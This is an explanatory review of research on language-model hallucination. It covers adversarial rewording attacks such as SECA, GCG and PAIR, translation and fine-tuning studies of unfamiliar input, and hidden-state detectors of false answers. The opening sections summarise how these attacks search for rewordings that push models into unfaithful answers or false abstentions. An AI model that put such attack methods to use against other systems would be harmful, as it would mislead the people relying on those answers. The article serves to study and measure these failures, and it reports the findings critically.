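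Word replacement performs poorly in large part because of the meaning check. During the search, GCG used a quick similarity score to stay near the original question, and a language model checked equivalence only at the end. Sharma and colleagues varied the similarity threshold on two small models. With thresholds from 0.75 to 0.90, GCG appeared to succeed on every question, but at least 84% of the results failed the final check. At 0.99, the final check reduced the success rate from 80% to 20% on one model and from 83% to 17% on the other. Most of the apparent fragility therefore came from questions whose meaning had changed. Each test seems to have used only about a dozen questions, but the effect is very large.

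Even people don't fully agree on whether a reworded question keeps its meaning. In a check on 150 examples, the two annotators' judgments of equivalence had a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.68 and 0.64. A better checker would therefore not settle every case, because the line between equivalent and non-equivalent questions is itself unclear.

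### Seventy percent on GPT-5 mini

For the five commercial models, the attacker could see only the answers, so SECA's search kept the rewordings whose answers a language model judged least faithful. Depending on the model, the search succeeded on 10% to 40% of questions in ANAH-v2, 16% to 51% in FailSafeQA and 47% to 70% in FaithEval. The 70% was for GPT-5 mini, whose share of faithful answers on FaithEval fell from 72% to 22%.

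That figure is based on few questions. Sharma and colleagues give the size of each test as 100 examples, but the commercial models' results all fit a test of about 50, and 70.3% is 26 out of 37. A standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 83%. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is another source of error. Human annotators agreed with 75% and 87% of the hallucinations it flagged. The same model also guided the search, so the search will tend to find some answers that the model wrongly flags.

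Larger models were not clearly more resistant to SECA. On the Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, its success rate was 33%, 22% and 34% on FailSafeQA, and 35%, 59% and 61% on FaithEval. Accuracy on the original questions, however, rose with size on all three datasets. On FaithEval, GPT-5 chat failed on 57% of attacked questions, GPT-5 mini on 70% and GPT-5 nano on 52%. The samples were so small that a modest trend could go unnoticed, and the study left out the largest reasoning models.

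All these rates describe a worst case, and Sharma and colleagues are explicit that they are looking for a lower bound on faithfulness.

### "Unable to answer"

Many of the successful attacks ended with the model declining to answer. Sharma and colleagues had a language model label each failure, allowing more than one label. These are the shares involving abstention and the shares involving fabricated or unsupported content:

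| Attack | Models | Abstention | Fabricated or unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | open-weight | 46% | 9% |
| GCG | open-weight | 40% | 6% |
| PAIR | open-weight | 44% | 9% |
| SECA | open-weight | 56% | 6% |
| SRA | open-weight | 33% | 9% |
| PAIR | commercial | 23% | 20% |
| SECA | commercial | 23% | 11% |

Sharma and colleagues point out that GCG, AutoDAN and the open-weight version of SECA searched for questions that made the phrase "Unable to answer" more probable. This explains only part of the abstention, because PAIR had no such target and 44% of its successes on open-weight models still involved abstention, slightly more than for GCG. The smaller models seem to abstain readily once the wording becomes awkward.

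In four of the nine successful attacks the paper prints, the model replies, "Unable to answer based on given passages." These were four different models, so they were probably instructed to give this reply when a passage lacks the answer. If the passage does answer the question, the reply is a false statement about the text, so it is an unfaithful answer and not just a refusal.

In three of the four printed cases, the rewording gives the model some reason to decline:

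- A question about the number of shares in a company became one about the "total number per share of common stock", which makes no sense.
- A question about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake became one about the "leading theory", and the passage describes a dispute over the cause.
- A question about a lender's competitors became a request for "which companies" compete with it, while the quoted part of the filing lists only types of institution.

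The fourth case is a real failure. According to the passage, chickens in Wyoming had fewer diseases after farmers eliminated the local hawks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave this answer to the original question about what would happen next, but declined to answer a close paraphrase of it.

Abstentions also need a different remedy from fabrications. A developer could reduce abstentions by making the model more willing to answer, but that might well produce more fabrications, so a single success rate that combines the two is a poor guide to what needs fixing. If GPT-5 mini's failures on FaithEval had the same mix as SECA's successful attacks on commercial models overall, removing the abstentions would lower its failure rate from 70% to about 54%. The makeup of the remaining failures is less clear. Of those SECA attacks, 29% involved faulty reasoning and 11% a misreading of the passage, but at least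 19% had none of the study's five labels.

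## The view that hallucination begins where the input is unfamiliar

This view starts from fabrications that the adversarial view leaves out, such as the invented medicine's manufacturer. A model learns to write fluently from every sentence in its training data, but it can learn who makes a medicine only from the few sentences that mention it. It should therefore be able to write fluently about more than it knows. When an input is unlike the training data, the model still produces well-formed text, but little constrains that text to match the facts or a document in the prompt.

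The idea took shape in machine translation, where errors are easier to check because every output has a source sentence.

### One extra word

A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into hidden states, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder is in effect a language model with access to the source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used a simple search to find inputs that made such systems write translations unrelated to the source. They took sentences that the system translated acceptably, inserted a single token, and counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one.

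According to *Hallucination*, an undated summary on a personal website, the search succeeded on 73% of sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations instead of only the most likely one. A very small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, hallucinated about 15% of the time. These are worst-case rates because the search tried several kinds of token in several positions. Adding perturbed sentences to the training data reduced the hallucinations, mainly for the kinds of token and the positions that the new sentences contained, as we would expect if unfamiliar input was the problem.

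In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that memorisation makes some sentences more prone to hallucination than others. They trained ten German-to-English systems on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. A pair's memorisation value was the difference in translation quality between the systems that had trained on it and those that had not. They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the random ones. With a cruder measure of memorisation, which required the whole output to match the reference, the gap shrank to 8 against 4.

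This complicates the view, because all 200 sentences were in the training data. But many of the memorised ones are odd, such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" and a string of powers of two. When few training sentences resemble a given sentence, a system has little to generalise from and may learn it by rote. Adding one word is then enough to produce an input the system has not memorised. On this reading, an input is unfamiliar when the training data contains little that resembles it, even if the sentence itself is there. Raunak and colleagues did not test whether the memorised sentences were unlike the rest.

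### Medical text and everyday German

In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) used ordinary sentences instead of artificially inserting words. They trained a German-to-English system on medical text, then gave it sentences from software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. It translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

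One of the researchers judged 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had produced them. A hallucination was a translation that was at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source:

| System | Medical text | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 2% | 35% |
| Older statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference translations | 2% | 2% |

The human translations show that the judgments are noisy, so the neural system's 2% on medical text may not be hallucination. The other domains were not simply harder to translate. When Müller and colleagues trained a neural system on all five domains, the average BLEU score (word overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100) on the four non-medical ones rose from 11.7 to 35.4.

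The older, statistical system was trained on the same medical text as the neural one and scored about as badly outside it (11.8 BLEU), but it produced broken sentences instead of fluent inventions. Unfamiliar input explains why both systems failed, but not why only the neural one hallucinated much. That difference comes from their design, because statistical systems have an explicit mechanism that makes them cover the source and neural systems do not.

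Training may be part of the explanation. A translation system normally learns to predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use it has only its own earlier words, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) gave a system trained on medical text sentences from other domains. They compared the probability it assigned to each word of the correct translation with the probability it assigned to each word of a random medical sentence. After the first few words, the probabilities were similar. So if the system starts with the wrong words, the source sentence does little to correct the words that follow.

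They then trained the system further on its own complete translations, scoring each by its similarity to the reference. Depending on the starting model, this cut hallucinations outside the medical domain from 35% to 29% or from 33% to 26%. Roughly four-fifths of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can't be the main cause. Searching harder for a probable translation increased hallucinations. In the system that had started at 33%, the rate rose from 27% to 39% as the beam grew from one candidate to 50. The model assigned many of the hallucinations a high probability, so they weren't caused by too limited a search.

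### Catching a translation that has left its source

If a hallucinated translation doesn't depend on its source, the decoder should attend little to the source while producing it. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) induced hallucinations by inserting an "unknown word" token at the start of the translation, and found that the model largely ignored the source while it hallucinated.

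Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, turned this into a detector for spontaneous hallucinations. For each source token j, they compute πⱼ, the share of the decoder's attention that the token receives, averaged over the whole translation. One score measures how far these shares are from an even spread over the n source tokens:

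½ · Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

With four source tokens and shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is ½ × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.60. A high score means that nearly all the attention is on a few tokens, often punctuation. Another score is the average Wasserstein distance between the shares and their four nearest matches among good translations of similar length. The combined detector applies the simple score first, then uses the comparison with good translations to check translations that the simple score does not flag.

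On 3,415 German-to-English translations labelled by people, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the model's average confidence in its own words. An outside model trained to match sentences across languages reached 0.92. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, the combined detector also had to flag 48% of the other translations, far too many for most uses. The combined detector's AUROC was 0.97 on translations wholly unrelated to the source, but only 0.79 on those that kept some connection to it.

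The shift here is the difference between one translation's attention patterns and those of good translations. The method does not measure how far the source sentence is from the training data. It supports the claim that hallucinated translations are detached from their source, but not that unfamiliar input causes this.

Even that part of the account may not apply to other tasks. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) applied the method to 1,116 summaries and got a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where guessing gives 50%. It concludes that attention reveals when a model has disengaged from its source, but not when an error arises after the attention step. A summary can misstate a passage that the model attended to normally. General-purpose language models also fail differently as translators.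 Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination* reports that when researchers perturbed ChatGPT's input, it never fell into the repetitive loops common in older systems, though it sometimes wrote too much or failed to translate at all.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text supplies most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning on a much smaller set of example answers teaches it how to respond. The people who write those answers may include facts that the model never learned. Many researchers suspected that fine-tuning on such answers teaches a model to make things up.

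Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the suspicion on one of Google's PaLM 2 models in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the pretrained model each factual question under ten different prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. A fact was "unknown" if none of the answers was right, and "highly known" if every greedy answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

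The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer the known ones. As it did learn them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple linear equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set that consists of known examples the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the corresponding share for unknown examples. A model should score about 44% after learning a set of only known facts, and about 29% after learning a set of only unknown facts.

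The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes through a set of unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known questions was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training on the same set stopped at its best point, after five to ten passes. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the mixed sets made almost no difference, since the model had learned few of them. Training on unknown facts therefore does harm mostly when it goes on too long.

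Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds. Their best evidence is that it also made errors on types of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning set. For example, training it on answers it didn't already know to "Where is X located?" could cause errors on "Who founded Y?".

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and found the same basic result, but explained it differently. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the fine-tuning set fell about 15 points from a peak of 93% as the main test model learned new facts, but stayed high when the set contained only known ones. They then tested made-up facts about places, some with name-like labels such as "Bergadena" and others with labels such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena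 is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, but learning the same about Loc_fcfb42 did almost no harm, even when the model learned a million such facts.

This result is hard to reconcile with either the idea of a learned habit or a simple version of the unfamiliarity view. Both sets train the model to state things it has no grounds for, so both should have taught the habit, and a random code is surely the less familiar of the two. The harm seems to come from new facts overwriting old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This account also fits Sun and colleagues' 2025 finding, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

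If overwriting is the cause, a model should be able to learn new facts without the errors. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities drifted from those of a copy saved after one pass of training on known facts. With the penalty, the model lost about 2 points on old facts instead of about 15, and it still learned nearly as many new ones. Mixing old facts back into the training data may be less effective. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new individuals quickly degraded what a model had learned about earlier ones, and mixing in old facts only partly prevented this.

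### Choosing what the model does when it doesn't know

Forgetting explains new errors on questions the model used to get right, but not its answers to questions it could never have answered correctly. For those questions, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model falls back on a "blind guess" it learned in fine-tuning.

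When a fine-tuning example is unfamiliar, nothing in the model connects that question to its answer. The model can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. If U is the set of unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and L is the training loss, the best guess is

P\* = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over i in U.

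The question does not appear in this sum. With the usual loss, P\* is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model's output distribution would approach P\* as test questions became less familiar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one fine-tuning set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the correct answer to every unfamiliar example was B or C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the model trained on the even set spread its guesses over all four letters, while the other split them between B and C.

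Open-ended trivia questions gave a similar result. A model fine-tuned on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to the unfamiliar examples with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. As a control, a third model was fine-tuned with "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen examples, and its use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar a question was. The model must therefore have some internal signal of familiarity that fine-tuning can link to a response.

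Rewards work in the same way. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. A random guess among four options then scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. If abstaining also loses 3 points, guessing is better, and the model learned to guess. If abstaining scores 0, it is better than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 60%, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

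Developers cannot give a model a fact it lacks, but they can influence whether it names a company or admits it doesn't know when asked about an invented medicine. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of a fine-tuning set with "I don't know", the share of test questions answered wrongly fell from 57% to about 22%, but the share answered correctly also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

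A larger test on realistic data points the same way. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on about 3,500 conversations, after removing claims that the base model did not seem to know. One version used an existing filter based on the probability that the model gives each claim. Their own version, Recall Rewrite, kept a claim only if the model could recall it in reply to several differently worded questions. The models then wrote biographies of 500 people. The false-claim counts here follow from the published percentages:

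| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Probability filter | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56%, but partly because the model refused to write half the biographies, and some of the rewritten training examples were themselves refusals. The probability filter gives cleaner evidence, since it removed about a third of the false claims and hardly changed the number of true ones. This suggests that unfamiliar material in fine-tuning encourages invention, though more than half of that model's claims were still unsupported.

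### Errors on familiar material

Fluent rewordings of easy questions, such as SECA's, are hard to explain on this view, because a model that can solve 24 = 2p doesn't lack information about doubling. The same difficulty arises with the test cases in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), where models took a shortcut to a wrong answer even though they had access to the relevant facts when tested on them separately.

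A defender of this view can reply that text which looks ordinary to a person may still be rare in the model's training data. Low perplexity doesn't rule this out, because researchers often compute it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and its predictions are weak evidence of how often algebra problems in that form appeared in another model's training data. The translation experiments partly support the reply, since a common word at the start of a sentence looks harmless to a reader but was enough to make a system hallucinate if it had never trained on such sentences.

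The reply can explain away any counterexample. If a prompt counts as unfamiliar because the model fails on it, then models fail only on unfamiliar prompts by definition. In a proper test, researchers would rank equivalent rewordings of a prompt by rarity before looking at the answers, then check whether the model fails more often on the rarer ones. They could measure rarity with the target model's own probabilities or by searching published training data.

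The fine-tuning studies have a milder version of this problem. Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues classify a fact or question by how often the pretrained model gets it wrong. This is sensible for choosing training examples, but it can't show that unfamiliarity caused the original errors.

It also puts common misconceptions in the wrong category. A model may repeat a myth under every prompt because it has seen it thousands of times, yet these measures would then class the question as unknown or unfamiliar. Raunak and colleagues produced an extreme case of this in translation. They paired 21 German sentences with unrelated English ones and put 1,000 copies of each pair in the training data. The system reproduced the wrong translations perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100. On ordinary test sentences it scored 33.9, compared with 33.7 for a system trained without the bad pairs.

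Few inputs could be more familiar than a false sentence that appeared 1,000 times in the training data. A defender of the view could say that a model repeating such a sentence has learned what its data contained, and that the view was only about gaps in knowledge. That is reasonable, but the narrower view no longer covers every fluent falsehood. The remedies also differ, since a missing fact calls for abstention or a reference document, while a learned myth calls for better training data.

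## Measuring the shift inside the model

Outsiders can rarely check whether a question resembles a model's training data, so some researchers have looked for a distribution shift inside the model instead. A detector could use such a shift to flag false answers without knowing the correct answers. The shift might also show how the errors arise, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### Shifts from one layer to another

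HalluShift, a detector from April 2025, is based on the hypothesis that a model's hidden states change unusually between layers when its answer is false. According to Dasgupta's master's thesis, *From Vigilance to Veracity* (2025), the detector compares layers a fixed distance r apart, with r chosen using validation data. In a 32-layer model with r = 2, it compares layer 1 with layer 3, layer 3 with layer 5, and so on up to layers 29 and 31, which makes 15 pairs.

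For each token and each pair of layers, HalluShift computes two numbers. One is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states,

C = (hₗ · hₗ₊ᵣ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊ᵣ‖),

and the other is the Wasserstein distance,

W = the minimum over γ of E‖u − v‖,

which HalluShift computes after applying the softmax function to each state. We can picture the resulting numbers as piles of sand. A plan γ specifies how much sand to move from each place u to each place v. The cost of a plan is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it moves, and W is the cost of the cheapest plan. Guerreiro and colleagues used the same distance to compare attention patterns in translation.

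Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (2, 1, 0) at one layer and (1, 2, 0) two layers later. The cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Softmax turns the two states into (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). To turn the first into the second, 0.42 of the probability has to move one place, so W = 0.42.

This calculation needs a distance between places, but the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary. If we reordered them so that the first two were at opposite ends, the sand would travel twice as far and W would be 0.84, although the model would be the same and the cosine similarity would still be 0.8. Some software ignores the places and compares only the values, which makes W 0 in this example because both states contain the same three values. The formula in the thesis fits either version. A classifier can learn from either number, but neither is the distance the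 hidden state moved.

Softmax also exaggerates large values. An entry that is 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much probability, so a few large entries could determine the result.

HalluShift makes these comparisons for attention as well as for hidden states, then averages each measurement over the T tokens of the answer:

φ = (1/T) Σₜ Wₜ

Averaging W over a whole answer can hide the shift because, under the same hypothesis, falsehoods tend to occupy small parts of otherwise accurate answers. If W jumps by 0.20 at the one wrong token in a 20-token answer, the average rises by only 0.01.

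The detector's other features come from token probabilities, and some of them avoid this problem. They include the lowest confidence in the answer and the average absolute change in confidence from one token to the next. If the model's top probabilities for four successive tokens are 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.92, the lowest is 0.30 and the average change is 0.42, so the one doubtful token stands out. A small neural network combines all the features into a single score.

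Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT++*, extended the detector and compared both versions with HaloScope, an earlier detector that looks for geometric patterns in hidden states. These are the AUROCs on two question-answering sets:

| Model and test set | HaloScope | HalluShift | HalluShift++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.899 | 0.927 |
| OPT-6.7B, TyDiQA | 0.810 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
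| LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.786 | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TyDiQA | 0.940 | 0.876 | 0.897 |

HalluShift did better in three of the four tests. However, HalluShift trains on labelled answers and HaloScope on unlabelled ones, so HaloScope is not a demanding baseline. On HaluEval, HalluShift's accuracy was 0.88 on dialogue, where the baseline scored 0.66, and 0.92 on questions, where the baseline scored 0.95. HaluEval is a doubtful test of internal signals, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu could separate its true and false answers almost perfectly by their wording.

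### How much the layer shifts contribute

A good overall score could come mostly from the token probabilities. HalluShift++ offers some evidence on this because it was built mainly to detect errors in picture descriptions, where the original detector did badly. Across eight models and two datasets, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.515 to 0.711 and was below 0.60 in 12 of the 16 tests. HalluShift++ scored between 0.828 and 0.965.

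Much of HalluShift++'s improvement seems to have little to do with the model's layers. The method splits each description into short chunks, such as "car" or "red car", and scores each one separately. In one comparison, AUROC was 0.612 without splitting and 0.847 with the full method. When Nath and colleagues ranked the features for one model, the top two could both be computed from the text alone. They were a chunk's position in the description, with an importance score of 0.214, and the number of chunks, at 0.031.

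Position may predict errors because models describe the main objects first and then details they identify less reliably. The link may also reflect the labelling, which counts an object as hallucinated if it does not match the reference annotations. Minor objects that are in the picture but missing from the annotations would probably come late in a description, and flagging them would count as a correct detection.

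Lee and colleagues tested layer-to-layer change more cleanly. They trained a classifier only on how the size and direction of the hidden state changed between neighbouring layers, measured by length ratios and cosine similarities. The classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.798 over three models and three datasets, while a linear probe on the full hidden state at one well-chosen layer reached 0.952. The classifier left out the Wasserstein distance, attention and token probabilities, so this was not a test of HalluShift itself. The results suggest that layer-to-layer shifts carry some information about hallucination, but much less than the hidden states themselves.

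A distance or an angle measures how far a state has moved but not which way. If the states for a true answer and a false one turn by 30 degrees in opposite directions, each has the same cosine similarity to its original state.

### Adding context, round by round

Internal drift, the change in a hidden state as its context grows, might explain why models make errors in long conversations or with many retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues tested this on six open models with one to eight billion parameters, using questions from TruthfulQA. Over 15 rounds, they added snippets written by GPT-4o and revised by people to the context.

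Each question had two series of snippets. The relevant snippets were mostly accurate and on topic, with a few subtle errors. The paper describes the irrelevant snippets inconsistently, first as misleading content designed to cause hallucinations and later as factual information unrelated to the question. This inconsistency matters because repeating a planted falsehood is a different failure from being distracted by a true but irrelevant statement.

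With irrelevant snippets, the reported hallucination rate reached 100% for every model by round 5. With relevant snippets it rose less, for example from 78% after one snippet to about 90% after 15 for Llama-3.2 1B. The abstract describes the growth as monotonic, but the published rates for Falcon3-7B with relevant snippets were 82%, 88%, 90%, 88%, 92%, 98% and 90%. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 questions rather than TruthfulQA's full 817. With 50 questions, the 95% interval for a rate of 90% runs from about 79% to 96%, so the ups and downs may be noise.

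The rates are also so high partly because of how Wei and colleagues count hallucinations. An answer counts as one if it fails any of three automatic tests:

- Its BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning to the best reference answer, is below 0.7.
- It contains a name, number or technical term that none of the reference answers contains.
- A separate language model finds that none of the reference answers supports it.

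A correct answer with one additional true detail could fail the second test or the third.

The similarity scores suggest a more serious problem. In the later rounds, five different models had the same average BERTScore to four decimal places, 0.8228 with relevant snippets and 0.8119 with irrelevant ones. Different models' answers are unlikely to match the references so equally. This could have happened if the scored text included the snippets, which were the same for every model, and the software read only the beginning of each long text. A measure of word overlap fell steadily as snippets accumulated, from 0.120 to 0.018 for Falcon3-7B, which fits this explanation. If so, the tests may have counted names from the snippets as the models' inventions, and the hallucination rate would have risen whatever the models answered.

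### Drift that comes with length

Wei and colleagues report that four measures of internal drift increased, then levelled off after about five to seven rounds. The cosine distance between hidden states does not consistently follow this pattern. For Llama-3 8B with relevant snippets, it was 0.193 in round 1, 0.239 in round 3 and 0.212 in round 15. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with irrelevant snippets, it fell from 0.139 in round 1 to 0.063 in round 9, while the reported hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%.

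They also conclude that relevant context generally moves the hidden states further than irrelevant context, which they interpret as deeper absorption of its meaning. In round 15, relevant context moved the hidden states further in Llama-3 8B (0.212, versus 0.198 for irrelevant context), but less far in Qwen2.5-7B (0.228 versus 0.273) and Falcon3-7B (0.307 versus 0.343).

The other three measures concern attention and depend heavily on prompt length. One is entropy, which rises as attention spreads out. Attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n, so making a prompt ten times longer can add 2.3 even if nothing goes wrong. The increases in the study were mostly between 0.6 and 2.3.

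Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. KL(P‖M) is Σ P ln(P/M) and measures how far P departs from M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, if they do not overlap. To compare attention over a short prompt with attention over a long one, Wei and colleagues padded the shorter list with values close to zero. This padding alone makes the divergence large. If attention is spread evenly over 10 tokens in one prompt and over 1,000 in the other, the divergence is 0.665.

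The measured values levelled off at about 0.69 for all six models, just below the maximum. At the same time, the third attention measure, a correlation between token rankings by attention, approached zero. Wei and colleagues call this point "attention locking" and argue that hallucinations are then hard to correct. They report a correlation of about −0.66 between this convergence and how correctable the hallucinations are, but they describe no experiment in which anyone tried to correct a model. The values could have levelled off so close to the mathematical limit, and at nearly the same value for every model, because the prompts had become much longer than the original questions.

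The study also doesn't test whether drift is linked to hallucination. That would require comparing, for prompts of the same length, the drift for answers that went wrong with the drift for answers that stayed right. The study reports drift only as an average over a whole round, and the comparison is impossible in a round where every answer counts as a hallucination. Added context did change a model's hidden states, but so did the meaningless padding that Aleksandrov and colleagues used as a control.

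### The average difference between true and false answers

Lee and colleagues made the comparison missing from the drift study, although they used ready-made answers. They gave three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answers that were either true or false as input, and recorded the hidden state of the last token. Their data came from TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on source texts.

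They wanted to know whether detectors need to be as complicated as many recent ones are. The simplest option is to use only the mean shift, δ = μ(false) − μ(true), and score each answer by how far its hidden state lies along δ. These are the average AUROCs for this method and for several alternatives:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
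| Mean shift adjusted for correlations between the numbers | 0.920 |
| Full hidden state, without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Full hidden state, with regularisation | 0.952 |
| Full hidden state after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

Regularisation penalises large weights, which stops the classifier from fitting accidental patterns in the roughly 4,000 numbers of each hidden state. The best of these classifiers is a linear probe, and none of the more elaborate designs Lee and colleagues built for comparison did better. A small neural network, which could have learned curved boundaries between true and false, scored within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

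The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 shows that other directions matter too. They can help even if the true and false averages differ in only one direction, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, x and y. Both average 0 for true answers, and the only change for false answers is that x averages 1. In each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

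The mean shift is δ = (1, 0), so an answer's score along δ is its x value. The two averages are one standard deviation apart. If the x values follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.76.

By itself, y is useless, because it has the same distribution in both groups. But when x is high by chance, y is usually high as well, so y reveals part of the noise in x. The score x − 0.8y subtracts that part. The averages are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to

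1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. The separation is now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to about 0.88. In general, the best direction for normally distributed groups with the same spread is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances within each group.

In a real model, Σ has about eight million distinct entries, but the datasets contain only roughly 4,000 to 20,000 examples, so any estimate of Σ is noisy. A method that reduces this noise raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap to 0.952. Lee and colleagues infer that the signal itself is simple and that complicated detectors are mostly compensating for a difficult estimation problem. The evidence supports this inference well for ready-made answers.

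### Why removing the mean shift leaves nothing

The fall to 0.499 is weaker evidence that the signal lies along δ than it appears, because removing δ almost inevitably causes such a fall for a linear classifier. In the two-dimensional example, removing δ leaves only y, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 even though y contributed a good deal to the best score.

The same thing happens in 4,000 dimensions. A linear classifier scores a hidden state h as w·h plus a constant, so the average scores for false and true answers differ by w·δ. After the researchers remove δ from every state, the two averages are the same for any w. Logistic regression, the method they used, then minimises its training error by setting every weight to zero, which is equivalent to guessing. The result is 0.499 rather than exactly 0.5 because they estimated δ on one part of the data and tested on another.

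This would also happen if the two groups were English and French sentences, or questions and statements. So the result confirms that a linear classifier depends on a difference in averages, but we learn little from it about hallucination in particular. Removing δ and then training a nonlinear classifier on what remains would be more informative.

δ accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states, and the information is spread widely over their individual numbers, so δ is not a single switch in the network. A probe that used only 100 randomly chosen numbers still reached an AUROC of 0.840. When Lee and colleagues selected the 20 most useful numbers separately in five parts of the data, only four appeared in all five selections.

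A difference in averages can also reflect something other than truth. If false answers in a dataset were longer or used more dramatic words, δ would include that difference. Lee and colleagues checked length, which gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, so length can't explain the results. They did not report the same check for wording, which matters more here because wording separates true from false answers so well in HaluEval.

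### Directions that do not transfer

The δ directions from different datasets were only slightly similar. The cosine between the directions from two datasets ranged from 0.075 to 0.154, compared with about 0.013, ignoring the sign, for two typical random directions in a space of this size. If δ represented falsehood in general, the directions should be more similar than this.

Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, with its own direction. To test this, they split TruthfulQA in two by question category and computed δ for each half. The cosine similarity between the two halves' δ was 0.85, about seven times the similarity between datasets. They take this as evidence that the directions don't mainly reflect how each dataset was put together.

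But both halves of TruthfulQA have the same format, labelling rules and style of false answer, so they would agree just as well if δ mainly reflected these features. A better test would compare datasets from different teams that contain the same type of hallucination, or put different types into one common format.

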